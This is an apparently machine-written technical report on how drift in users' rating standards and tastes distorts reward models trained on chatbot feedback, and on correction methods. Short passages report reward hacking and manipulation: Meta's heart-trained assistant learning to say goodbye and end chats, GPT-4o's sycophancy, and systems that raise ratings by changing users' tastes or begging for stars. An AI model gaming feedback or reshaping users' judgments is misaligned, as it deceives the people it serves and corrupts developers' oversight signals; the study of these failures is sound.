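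Early reviews are also a limited measure of whether a game has got worse, because they barely changed when developers publicly admitted to failures such as outages and lost progress. The score from all reviews did fall after these failures, by 2.9 points for those after the launch and 1.0 for those before it, but only 25 failures came after the launch, so the difference could be chance. The failures mostly produced more complaints, and the prompt had added far more praise than complaints, so failures of this kind could still lower the score.

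The prompt did little immediate harm to the ratings' usefulness for choosing between games. With 50 reviews per game, the rank correlation between players' scores and those of professional critics was 0.42 before the launch and 0.41 after. With 200 reviews per game, it fell from 0.42 to 0.39, and to 0.35 by 2021–22, though the games may have changed since the critics reviewed them.

Chen and colleagues expect the same effects with feedback buttons on AI assistants, where a company may watch the approval rate for signs of problems, but they have not tested this.

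### Whether crowded scores have lost information

Filippas and colleagues distinguish a compressed scale from lost information, although Chen and colleagues argue that research on inflation confuses the two. In an appendix to their 2020 draft, Filippas and colleagues point out that if every score rose by the same amount and then moved closer to the new average, no information would be lost. Information is lost when workers of different quality receive the same top score, because no later correction can separate them. Researchers still dispute how much of the crowding on a particular site is of this kind.

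On the labour market, differences between workers explained less of the variation in scores over time, which suggests that the scores became less informative. This inference assumes that the spread of workers' abilities stayed the same. If the weakest workers left, the rest would be more alike, and differences between them would explain less of the variation even if employers rated as carefully as before.

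The number of jobs per worker also affects the result. Filippas and colleagues measured how much of the variation in a quarter's scores each worker's own average explained. Each average includes the score it is meant to explain, so even if scores were pure chance, the averages would explain about half the variation if everyone did two jobs and about a fifth if everyone did five. If workers were doing more jobs per quarter by 2016, part of the decline could come from this. The researchers got similar results with other minimum numbers of jobs, which makes this effect less likely to be the main cause.

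Some of the disagreement also comes from the number of ratings behind each score. Suppose a good worker gets a perfect score on 95% of jobs and a mediocre one on 85%. After five jobs, the good worker has a 77% chance of a perfect record (0.95⁵) and the mediocre one has a 44% chance (0.85⁵), so a perfect average is weak evidence that a worker is good. After 100 jobs, the good worker will have about five imperfect scores and the mediocre one about 15, so they are easy to tell apart. A popular game on Steam can collect hundreds of reviews in a month, whereas many freelancers have only a few in total, so the same crowding of scores can be harmless on Steam but serious on a freelancing site.

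Customers who understand a site's rating scale still can't use it to tell apart sellers who share the top score. *What's in an Airbnb Five-Star Rating?* estimates that grouping different levels of quality under five stars harms customers on average, even if they know exactly which levels five stars covers.

BlaBlaCar's new star labels in 2016 raised the average rating, and ratings became better at predicting later reviews. A high average therefore doesn't prove that ratings have lost information. But new labels can only improve ratings given after the change. If a passenger gave five stars to both a good ride and a better one in 2015, the new labels don't show which she preferred.

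## What goes wrong when ratings from different times are pooled into one reward

Suppose a company trains a reward model on every star rating its chatbot has ever received. Version A averaged 4.0 stars two years ago. Version B is slightly worse, and the same users would have given it 3.8 then. But users have since become 0.4 stars more lenient, so B now averages 4.2. The pooled ratings therefore put B 0.2 stars ahead of A, even though B is the worse version.

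If the spread c stays the same and noise averages out, the measurement equation gives

average for B − average for A = c · (x_B − x_A) + (b_new − b_old).

Here the first term is −0.2 and the second is +0.4. The ranking is wrong whenever the change in leniency favours the worse version and is larger than the real difference. Collecting more ratings reduces the noise but does not change the second term, so the company would become more confident in the wrong ranking.

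The mistake can also affect future versions. If B uses more exclamation marks than A, B's higher ratings may lead the learned reward to give higher scores to text with exclamation marks, and training will then produce more of them.

The error comes from comparing versions that people rated at different times. If half of A's ratings had come from the lenient period, its average would be 4.2 and the two versions would tie. With the same mix of dates as B, A would lead by the correct 0.2 stars.

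### Why the ratings alone can't correct the error

To keep the algebra short, let c be 1, so that a rating of item i at time t is b(t) + x_i(t) plus noise. Now pick any amount d(t) for each date, add it to leniency and subtract it from satisfaction:

[b(t) + d(t)] + [x_i(t) − d(t)] = b(t) + x_i(t).

In the example, leniency may have risen by 0.4 stars while B is 0.2 stars worse than A, or leniency may have stayed constant while B is 0.2 stars better. Both explanations produce the same ratings, so we can't tell from the ratings which is true. Training a reward model without dates amounts to assuming that leniency stayed constant.

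The company needs outside information to choose between them. It could ask today's users to rate some of A's old answers. If they give 4.4 stars, and people enjoy those answers as much as they did two years ago, leniency must have risen by 0.4. The shared answers then force d to be equal at both dates, and adding the same amount everywhere doesn't affect any comparison. If the spread may have changed too, the company needs at least two shared answers that people like to different degrees. It could also use raters whose standard is known to be fixed, or a second measure of satisfaction that doesn't drift.

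*Who Drifted* (2026) checks for drift in AI judges, which are language models that score other systems' outputs. The judge regularly re-scores a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. Since the items and labels never change, any lasting change in the scores must come from the judge.

The same test works less well on people, because their satisfaction with a fixed answer can change. Someone who was delighted by an answer in 2023 may enjoy it less after two years of using better chatbots. If she rated it again, a lower rating would show that her reaction had changed, but not whether she enjoyed the answer less or was judging it by a higher standard.

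### Chatbot users became harder to satisfy

Scores on many marketplaces rose over time, but the best evidence on chatbots shows people becoming harsher. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people write a prompt and compare answers from two anonymous language models. Voters can pick the better answer, declare a tie or say that both are bad. Many of the models were fixed versions, so the researchers could examine 1.26 million votes cast on pairs of unchanged models between May 2023 and August 2024.

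For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average share of 17.1% over the period. Most pairs were on the site for only a few months, so this trend combines many short, overlapping records. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to compare directly. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall, between early and late votes about five months apart.

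New voters can't explain the whole rise, because the same voters also became harsher:

| Votes compared, always on unchanged pairs | Rise in "both are bad" per month |
|---|---|
| All votes | 1.71 points |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 points |
| Same voter on the same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 points |
| First votes of people who joined later | 1.25 points |

The researchers identified voters by network address, so one "voter" may be a family or an office. The third row is less precise than the others because it is based on only 11,642 votes.

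People might also have started asking harder questions. The data don't include prompts or answers, but they include each prompt's language and labels for its subject and difficulty. Adjusting for these lowered the trend only slightly, to 1.63 points a month, and the trend was still 1.30 points a month for easy questions in English. Differences that the labels don't capture could explain some of the remaining trend.

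Chen and colleagues can't tell whether voters applied a stricter standard or noticed more of an answer's faults, which is closer to lower satisfaction. They suggest that people had grown used to better AI, which is plausible. But the average quality of the models on the site rose almost in a straight line over the period, so anything else that grew steadily would fit equally well.

Drift on this scale can hide real progress. The researchers estimate that a typical model on the site in August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet across all models, "both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last. A developer who used these votes to measure how often models gave bad answers, without adjusting for the date, would conclude that the models had not improved.

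Choices between two answers were much more stable. In 2024, when voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about two thirds of the time, with no trend. A change in leniency alone would produce this pattern, because a voter judges both answers at the same moment and b cancels out. Developers often train rewards on such choices. The risk is greater when people rate one answer on its own, with stars, thumbs, or a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable.

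### When ratings of different chatbots drift apart

On Chatbot Arena, 17 of the 18 most frequently judged models received more "both are bad" votes over time, so most of the drift was shared across models. But an experiment that followed the same people for four weeks found that drift depended on the chatbot.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a language model internally to make some versions warm and personal and others cool and formal. They randomly assigned one version to each participant, who talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday. After each conversation, participants rated it from 0 to 100. In total, 1,996 people gave about 37,600 ratings on each question.

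People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging after the twentieth. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while those of the cool versions rose by 0.19. A general change in leniency would have moved both groups in the same direction.

These changes nearly cancel out in the overall average, so correcting only for the average drift would change almost nothing. A reward trained on first conversations would overvalue warmth by about 7 points compared with opinions a month later. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training systematically overestimate how much people will like such behaviour in the long run.

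The drift also depended on which question people were asked. People found the warm and cool versions equally helpful, and this did not change significantly over the month. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Croes and Antheunis in which people likewise became less socially attracted to a chatbot over seven conversations in three weeks.

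Changing expectations could explain part of such drift. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), people's opinion of a chatbot improved more when it had met their expectations. Meeting them one standard deviation better was associated with about half a standard deviation more improvement. This is only a correlation, and people who enjoyed the chatbot may have been more willing to say that it met their expectations.

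These studies measure drift within the same people, but only over weeks or months. No published study seems to follow the same people's star or thumbs-up/down ratings of an everyday assistant over several years. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, recommends that future studies track people for 6–12 months.

### Lenient people and happy moments

Just as a film can look better than it is because someone rated it on a generous day, a learned reward can be too high for an answer because the rater was generous. This often does no harm, because training usually compares several answers to the same prompt. If people who ask for poems are generous, all answers to a request for a poem get the same undeserved increase in reward, and their order stays the same. The increase matters when it correlates with something the system can change in its answers, such as tone or length.

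Meta had a version of this problem when it trained its assistant on heart reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected a million examples of conversations, each labeled by whether the user left a heart on the assistant's last message. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so they raised the share with hearts to 10% in the training data. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with two others for helpfulness and safety.

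The company tested the resulting assistants on real users. Users left 9.7% more hearts for the assistant with a small weight on hearts than for the one with no weight, and 28% more for the one with a larger weight. But the predicted helpfulness of the answers fell by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the larger one. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.0% and 2.8%, respectively, and the assistant with the larger weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason.

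Users tend to leave hearts when a conversation is ending well, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The reward model treated goodbyes as a cause of these happy moments when they were a sign of them. *CharacterFlywheel* reports the same problem with thumbs-up clicks. Neither case involves drift over years, but a reward model could similarly credit an answer for a high rating it received because users were rating leniently at the time. Meta's model took only the conversation and the answer as inputs, so it could not directly adjust for the date or the person.

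The model did predict the effect of new versions well. Across ten versions of the assistant, the model's average score for each version on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when users tried that version. But each test compared groups of users over the same period, which removes any general drift, so the result doesn't show that hearts from different years mean the same thing.

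OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, shows why a test at a single point in time isn't enough. OpenAI believes the update's changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

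In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That fits the finding that warmth loses some of its appeal within a month. But OpenAI doesn't say when users gave the feedback or whether their standards had changed, so the episode is not evidence of rating drift.

### Scores that no correction can recover

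Suppose two answers would have earned 4.6 and 4.9 stars under the old standard. After users become 0.4 stars more lenient, the answers would earn 5.0 and 5.3, but the scale stops at 5, so both get 5. Subtracting 0.4 gives 4.6 for both, so knowing the exact size of the change doesn't recover the difference. Averages over many people may still separate the two answers if some raters are strict enough to give less than five stars.

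The evidence for this problem comes from marketplaces, and chatbot feedback may not cluster at the top of the scale. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 88,920 conversations with ChatGPT. A language model labelled 5% of them as expressing user satisfaction and 12% as expressing dissatisfaction. According to the paper, 1–3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback, and their opinions are often extreme.

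Feedback buttons can have a similar problem at the bottom of the scale. In Meta's data, a decent answer that got no heart has the same label as a terrible one. The reward model can still learn the difference if decent answers get hearts more often, but this takes many examples, and how often answers get hearts also depends on who uses the button.

### Systems that change how people judge them

A system trained on ratings can earn a higher reward by changing the people who give them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* illustrates this with Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. He values the first one a recommender shows him at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he values each later one at +100. After two, the recommender's total reward is 0, the same as if it had shown him nothing, but from the third onwards it gains by having converted him. Retraining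 it on Bob's new ratings would not help, because he now wants more conspiracy theories.

The paper proves a general version of this for simple cases in which one action permanently changes a person. If the changed person can give higher ratings on average than the original, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change. Planning less far ahead doesn't always stop a system from changing people. Clickbait gets a good reaction at first but erodes the viewer's trust later, so only a system that considers later reactions has a reason to avoid it.

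Bob's tastes change, but a system could also get higher ratings by changing someone's rating standard. A chatbot that begged for five stars might get them without improving its answers, just as some workers ask employers for good scores. In the measurement equation, begging would raise b and leave x unchanged, but a reward fitted to the ratings would rise as if the answers had improved.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots can change how people judge other things. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal problems over three weeks. The flattering chatbot made contact with other people less satisfying over time. But nobody seems to have shown that a deployed assistant has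 learned to lower its users' standards for its own answers.

### Testing on later ratings

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out ratings. If they choose these ratings at random, the training and test sets contain the same mix of dates, so the test doesn't measure how accurate the model will be if users later start rating differently. Suppose the model's RMSE on a random test set is 0.5 stars, and users then become 0.4 stars more lenient. New predictions are now 0.4 stars too low on average, and the RMSE rises to √(0.25 + 0.16), or 0.64.

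A random split can also make a model look better than it is, because the training data may include information that wouldn't have been available at the time of the prediction. The tool *SplitLight* (2026) checks recommender datasets for this "temporal leakage". Developers can avoid it by training on ratings up to a certain date and testing on later ones.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested models in this way in *Moral Change or Noise?*. They repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. The 404 people in the analysis changed their answer to the same question 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the question. A test on randomly chosen answers showed that the least consistent people were harder to predict. Only a test on later sessions showed that predictions for them also got worse with time.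 This decline was clear for models trained on three of the four sessions tested.

These were choices between two options, so asking people to choose rather than rate doesn't remove every kind of drift. It cancels out a change in how lenient someone is overall, but someone who starts to care more about a patient's children than about waiting time will choose differently than before.

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that language models predicted text less well the further its date was from that of their training data, and that their predictions worsened more for later text than for earlier text. This supports testing by date, although the finding concerns changes in writing, not in human judgment.

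Testing a reward model on later ratings can't show whether it ranks answers correctly. If the users in the opening example remain lenient, a model that gives version B 4.2 stars will predict its future ratings perfectly and still rank it above the better version A. If everyone becomes more lenient, the model's prediction errors will grow even if it ranks all answers correctly. To check how the model ranks A and B, the company would have to ask the same people to judge both at the same time.

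### Whose judgments should count

A real change in taste is harder to deal with than a changed standard, because the old and new ratings were both accurate when they were given. Suppose a user once gave long answers 5 stars and short ones 3, and now does the opposite. With equal numbers of old and new ratings, both kinds average 4, so the learned reward is the same for both, even though she preferred one kind in each period. If 70% of her ratings are old, long answers average 4.4 and short ones 3.6, so the system keeps giving her long answers although she now prefers short ones.

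Using only her latest ratings seems the obvious solution, but it would also reward a system for changing her taste. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight possible aims and finds a flaw in each. These are five of them:

| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to please |
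| The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | The system may resist later changes of mind |
| The one they would have had without the system | The system has no reason to help them improve their values |
| One chosen as correct | Somebody has to decide which it is |

The paper's most cautious proposal lets a system act only if every version of the person, before and after any change, would be at least as happy with the result as if the system had done nothing. This protects Bob, because his original self objects to the conspiracy theories. But when a person's past and future selves disagree strongly, doing nothing may be the only acceptable option.

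Other work favours different compromises. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that widely used systems with fixed targets, as in the third row of the table, could tie whole societies to outdated values. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) would limit how a system may change someone, based on what that person wants to become. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) considers serving the preferences people would have if they were better informed. This works when people's preferences change only because they have learned something new, but it leaves open what to do when a well-informed person's values change.

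Which choices a developer should learn from also depends on why someone changed. Some people in the kidney study came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. A developer should probably prefer their earlier choices if they were tired, and their later ones if they had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that a developer can't tell which it was from the choices alone, and recommend asking people for their reasons.

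## Ways to learn a reward from ratings that drift

Developers can correct a learned reward for drift in several ways, and each way depends on its own assumptions. The chatbot example can show where they disagree. Earlier, users rated version A only in the old period and version B only in the new one, so nobody could separate leniency from quality using the ratings alone. Suppose instead that the company tried B on a few users early and kept a few users on A later:

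| | Ratings of A | Average for A | Ratings of B | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old year | 900 | 4.0 | 100 | 3.8 |
| New year | 100 | 4.4 | 900 | 4.2 |

Users rate A 0.2 stars higher than B in both years, and they become 0.4 stars more lenient from the first year to the second. If the company pools the ratings from both years, A averages 4.04 and B averages 4.16, so the learned reward is higher for B, the worse version.

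### Fitting the drift and leaving it out of the reward

Koren's Netflix models had separate terms for changes in each user's leniency. A developer can fit similar terms to dated chatbot ratings and then leave them out when scoring answers. In the example, the company could fit

rating = quality of the version + term for the year + noise.

Both versions' averages rise by 0.4 stars, so the new year's term is 0.4. Subtracting it gives A a score of 4.0 and B a score of 3.8, which is the right order and gap.

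A developer who uses a fuller model has to decide which terms to drop from the reward. The developer should drop the user's leniency and day effects, because they would raise or lower every answer's score equally. The developer should keep the match between the user and the answer, and usually the answer's general reputation, although a change in reputation may only reflect who was rating at the time.

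This method assumes that the drift affects all answers equally. It also removes any real increase in users' enjoyment that is common to all answers. That doesn't change which answer scores highest, but the company can't use the adjusted ratings to check whether its users are happier than last year.

A drift term that is too flexible can absorb real improvements. Suppose the company moves everybody to a better version, C, on 1 March, ratings rise by 0.3 stars, and the model has a separate term for each month. With only March's ratings, either the month or the new version could explain the whole rise. Developers usually add a penalty on large terms, and if it is the same for both, the fit will assign about 0.15 stars to each, regardless of the real cause. Separate terms for each user on each day are even riskier, because a user who saw only C that day gave no ratings of another version to compare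 it with.

A smoother term can't fit a jump on launch day, so it leaves more of the improvement in the reward. But it would also fail to fit a sudden change in leniency, such as one caused by new labels on the stars. Keeping some users on the old version for a while is safer, because their ratings show how much of the jump C didn't cause.

Zafari, Moser and Baarslag (2018), in *Modelling and Analysis of Temporal Preference Drifts*, tested which parts of a rating model improve its predictions when allowed to change over time. They used ratings from the review sites Ciao and Epinions and the film site Flixster. Their model could vary users' tastes, "bias" (users' leniency combined with items' reputations), or both. Across all users, every version with changing bias predicted ratings significantly better than a similar model that ignored time. Versions in which only tastes changed were significantly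 better in only one of 18 comparisons.

The results were worse for people with fewer than five ratings. Letting bias change rarely improved predictions for them, and on Ciao it significantly increased the average error. Zafari and colleagues warn that a model with too little data can learn unrealistic patterns of change over time. Their tests support including drift terms when there is plenty of data, but they don't show that the developer should remove all of the changing bias from a reward, since part of it reflects changes in the items' reputations.

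### Discounting old feedback

A developer can also give old feedback less weight, or use a sliding window that drops everything before a certain date. If the chatbot company uses only the new year's ratings, A correctly leads by 4.4 to 4.2.

Partial discounting works less well here. If each old rating counts one-tenth as much as a new one, A leads by only 0.01 stars, and any weight above about 12% puts B ahead. A has so few recent ratings that, even at a weight of 10%, ratings from the stricter year make up nearly half of its average.

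Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply discounting to choices between two answers. They adapt direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices without fitting a separate reward first. For each choice, let

h = τ · log[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − τ · log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)],

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability that the original model gave to it, and τ is a scaling constant. Ordinary DPO makes h larger by minimising the sum of −log σ(h), where σ(h) = 1/(1 + e^(−h)). The new version multiplies each term by a weight:

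loss = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) · log σ(h).

Here t is the time step in which the person made the choice, T is the present, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, the latest choices have a weight of 1 and those made 50 steps earlier about 0.08. If the data cover 100 steps, the weighted average is about as noisy as a plain average of 39 steps.

Son and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. In one experiment, 10,000 choices came from one automatic judge up to a certain date and from another afterwards, and the model had to predict the second judge's choices. Discounting improved accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points over ordinary DPO when the judges disagreed on most pairs and the switch was recent. In another experiment, opinions on world affairs shifted gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. Accuracy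 was above 60% with discounting and around 55% without it. Adding the date to the prompt instead made little difference.

When preferences didn't change, discounting did as well as ordinary DPO. But the researchers created all the drift artificially, by relabelling or blending existing data. Nobody has yet shown the same gains on choices from people whose preferences changed naturally.

The best γ depends on how much preferences have moved, which a developer rarely knows. The paper's theory sets

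γ = 1 − √(B / (d · T)),

where B is an upper limit on the total movement of preferences and d is the number of features in the model. More movement means a smaller γ and faster forgetting. In one set of experiments, the researchers calculated γ from the date of the change. A change at step 80 of 100 gives γ = 0.77, for example. A company that knew that date could simply discard the older data.

With drift, the theory's guaranteed limit on the model's shortfall shrinks with the fourth root of the number of choices, compared with the square root in standard results without drift. Halving the limit therefore takes 16 times as much data instead of four times, if B stays the same.

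Another approach is to estimate the speed of forgetting from the ratings. The model in *Streaming Recommender Systems* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) lets each user's tastes and each film's qualities drift at random, by amounts learned from past data. The longer a user goes without rating anything, the less certain the model's estimate of their tastes becomes, and the more a new rating can change it. On a small MovieLens dataset, the researchers estimated a "half-time" of 3.12 years for users and 13.06 years for films. They interpret the first figure to mean that a rating still reflects half of a user's taste after 3.12 years.

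The half-time is only a rough guide to how fast tastes change, because it also depends on how uncertain the model initially was about the user. It is also hard to measure on MovieLens, where many users enter all their ratings within a few days. The model still predicted the next week's Netflix ratings from all earlier ones more accurately than Koren's timeSVD++, with an RMSE of 0.809 compared with 0.845.

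If tastes move in a steady direction, a model can try to extrapolate them. Lo, Liao and Chang (2015), in *Temporal Matrix Factorization for Tracking Concept Drift in Individual User Preferences*, estimated each user's tastes at successive dates, learned a rule for how those tastes changed between dates, and used it to predict the next step. This reduced RMSE by about 5% on Ciao compared with a model that ignored time. Most of the gain came from users whose tastes were changing at the time of the prediction. Lo and colleagues also doubt that recent ratings are always more important than old ones.

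### When old ratings are worth keeping

Koren found that discounting made his predictions worse, while Son's team found that it helped. The amount of data behind each estimate can explain much of the difference. Suppose a developer wants to know the current average rating for something, and has n_old old ratings and n_new recent ones. The true average has moved by D stars in between, and the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of s. Pooling all N ratings gives an expected squared error of

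(D · n_old / N)² + s² / N,

and using only the recent ones gives s² / n_new. Pooling is better when

D < s · √(1/n_old + 1/n_new).

If s = 1, the limit for a viewer with 20 old ratings of comedies and five recent ones is 0.5 stars, so the old ratings are worth keeping unless her opinion of comedies has moved by more than that. For a chatbot with 100,000 old ratings, 20,000 recent ones and the same s, the limit is 0.008 stars, so almost any drift is a reason to drop or correct the old ratings.

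Koren estimated the tastes of individual users who had each given about 200 ratings, spread over many kinds of film. His models also had separate terms for drift, which left less of it to distort the old ratings. Son's experiments instead used thousands of choices to estimate a single set of preferences, and in the hardest tests most of the older choices were the opposite of the current ones.

### Detecting a change and updating

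Discounting reduces the weight of old ratings at the same rate whether or not anything has changed. A system that is still in use can instead check for signs of change and update only when it detects them. This requires data on how people reacted to the system's actions.

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, prove that an assistant relying on remembered preferences can keep making mistakes after a user's preferences change. Without feedback after acting, its expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to time. With feedback, it makes at most about one mistake per change. For example, an assistant may have stored that a user likes Coke when she switches to Sprite. The stored preference is unambiguous, so the assistant doesn't ask what she wants and keeps bringing Coke. If she never comments afterwards, it gets no sign that anything is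 wrong. If she switches after the first 100 of 1,000 requests for a drink, the assistant makes 900 mistakes without feedback and one with it.

Asking questions beforehand solves a different problem, uncertainty that the assistant can recognise. It doesn't help when the assistant is confidently wrong, because then the assistant doesn't ask. When it does ask, a well-chosen question with four possible answers cuts the chance of a mistake to at most a quarter, and two such questions cut it to a sixteenth.

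Liang and colleagues tested this with simulated users whose preferences changed partway through. After a period of adapting to the new preferences, the assistants had to complete new tasks from memory, with no further feedback. These are their success rates:

| Assistant | Household and office tasks | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.8% | 27.0% |
| Memory, asks before acting | 35.7% | 56.0% |
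| Memory, corrected after acting | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| Memory, both | 68.8% | 70.3% |

In the household and office tasks, the assistant that only asked beforehand did worse than one with no memory, because it kept relying on outdated notes.

A change in one preference is no reason to forget the others. Someone who starts to want longer answers probably still wants accurate ones. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, describe a system that chooses one of four chatbot answers for a user and then sees her score for it, scaled from 0 to 1. It keeps a running average of its prediction errors for each user:

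new average = 0.3 × old average + 0.7 × latest error.

If the average error was 0.1 and the latest error is 0.6, the new average is 0.45, so a single bad prediction is enough to trigger the alarm. The system then tries less familiar answers for that user. When an error is larger than the user's average, the system also lowers its confidence in the features of the answer that caused the error, but not in other features.

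The researchers tested the system on the PRISM dataset of chatbot ratings. Partway through, they reversed the scores of half the users, so those users' favourite answers became their worst. The answers the system chose scored 0.641 on average, compared with 0.616 for a version without selective forgetting. The best of three sliding windows scored 0.560, barely better than choosing at random (0.542). When the researchers reversed no scores, the system scored 0.681, about the same as always choosing the answer with the highest predicted score (0.684).

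Real changes are rarely so clear, because people are often inconsistent, as the kidney study showed. Suppose a user contradicts her usual preference by accident in 10% of cases. An assistant that rewrote its memory after every contradiction would make about 100 false updates in 1,000 requests. If the slips were independent, waiting for two contradictions in a row would reduce the false updates to about ten, but the assistant would make one more mistake after each real change. Keswani and colleagues found that people were less consistent when the choice was difficult, so a contradiction on a difficult choice should count for less than one on an easy choice.

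A detector based on the size of errors also can't distinguish a change of taste from a change of leniency. If a user starts giving every answer 0.4 stars more, the errors grow and the system lowers its confidence in preference estimates that are still correct. The direction of the errors would help separate the two. Greater leniency makes almost all predictions too low, whereas a change in preference from short answers to long ones makes some too low and others too high.

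### Correcting stars with a second measure

If the platform has another measure of satisfaction that drifts less than stars, such as private answers or written comments, a developer can use it to predict the stars that later users would have given under the old standard. Filippas and colleagues did this for the labour market. The developer can then train the reward model on those predictions, or calculate the average gap between actual and predicted stars for each date and subtract it from all of that date's ratings. The predictions contain all the noise of the second measure. Subtraction keeps the detail in each person's rating, but assumes that everyone's standard moved by the same amount.

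The correction is only as accurate as the second measure. The labour market's corrected average for 2016 would be 4.25 stars if comments captured all of workers' real improvement, and 4.54 if they captured half of it. That difference is large enough to reverse many comparisons between workers from different years.

The second measure also has to be one that nobody is trying to raise. Employers' private scores began to inflate once the labour market published them. Similarly, if a chatbot company used return visits as its second measure and also trained the chatbot to bring people back, visits might rise without any gain in satisfaction.

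Response times could also help. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a model that infers someone's current preferences from a few example choices, without retraining. The choices alone don't always determine the underlying reward, but the paper proves that adding response times can make up for this. Intuitively, a quick choice suggests a strong preference and a slow one a near tie. The kidney study fits this, since longer response times went with less consistent answers. But people also get faster with practice, so response times would need their own correction for drift.

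### Comparing answers within one session

Leniency disappears if the same person judges two answers at the same time. Using the measurement equation without noise,

rating of A − rating of B = (b + c · x_A) − (b + c · x_B) = c · (x_A − x_B).

The person's leniency, b, cancels out of the difference between her two ratings. Her spread, c, changes the size of the difference but not its sign, so the answer she likes better still gets the higher rating.

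The same is true of any change in standard that preserves order. If her standard turns satisfaction x into g(x) stars, and g always gives more stars for more satisfaction, then g(x_A) > g(x_B) exactly when x_A > x_B. A developer who keeps only the order of the two ratings doesn't need to know g or how it has changed. The order is lost when both answers get the maximum five stars, but asking people directly which answer they prefer avoids that problem.

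In the example, the company would show each user an answer from A and one from B, and ask which is better. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual formula for such choices, gives the probability of choosing A as σ(x_A − x_B). If one star of difference counts as one unit, users choose A σ(0.2) = 55% of the time in both years, however lenient they become. The steady choices between models on Chatbot Arena fit this pattern.

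Developers can also turn existing scores into comparisons. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used data from 50 people who each watched a computer agent learn three games and continuously scored its behaviour. Nearly identical clips from different parts of a session often received very different scores, and people's standards seemed to shift within minutes. Ji and Chen suggest that viewers reward an agent for exploring at first and later expect it to head for the goal.

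The researchers therefore compared clips only if they came from the same five seconds. Each window contained ten clips, which made 45 pairs. They treated score differences below 5% of the scale as ties, trained a reward on these comparisons, and used it to continue the agent's training after the person had left. With feedback from the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, these agents performed better in all three games than agents whose reward was fitted to the raw scores. Performance dropped when the researchers removed the five-second limit, which supports the idea that standards were drifting.

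With feedback from all 50 people, comparing nearby clips did slightly worse than using raw scores in one game, so it doesn't make up for careless feedback. Deciding each pair by a vote among the 50 people's reward models solved this problem. In two of the games, the resulting agents outperformed agents trained with a reward designed by experts.

Comparisons within a session don't correct for changes in users' preferences or in the mix of users. If users who preferred A come to prefer B, their old comparisons will still favour A. For the mix of users, suppose casual users choose A over B 60% of the time and experts choose it 30% of the time. If casual users grow from half of the voters to 80%, A's share rises from 45% to 54%, and A becomes the winner without anyone changing their mind.

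It is also hard to compare versions judged in different sessions. If people compared version A only with version C in 2023, and version B only with C in 2025, then A and B can be compared only through C. This works if tastes stayed the same, but if users had grown tired of C's style by 2025, B would look too good. If the sessions share no version, the comparisons form two separate groups, and adding the same amount to every reward in one group would fit the data equally well.

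### The example with and without a change of taste

In the example so far, only leniency has changed. Now suppose that users' tastes have changed as well, and B is 0.2 stars better than A for today's users. The old year's averages are the same as before, but in the new year A gets 4.2 and B gets 4.4. The table assumes that the company collected equal numbers of side-by-side comparisons in the two years:

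| Method | Only leniency changed | Tastes changed too |
|---|---|---|
| *Correct answer for today's users* | *A by 0.20* | *B by 0.20* |
| Pool all ratings | B by 0.12 | B by 0.32 |
| Fit a term for each year | A by 0.20 | Tie |
| Count old ratings at 10% | A by 0.01 | B by 0.29 |
| Use only new ratings | A by 0.20 | B by 0.20 |
| Compare within sessions | A wins 55% | Tie |
| Compare within sessions, old choices at 10% | A wins 55% | B wins 54% |

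Fitting a term for each year and comparing within sessions both remove leniency, but they average A's old lead with B's new one. Discounting the raw ratings captures the change in taste but doesn't fully remove the leniency, so B's lead is too large in one column and A's is too small in the other.

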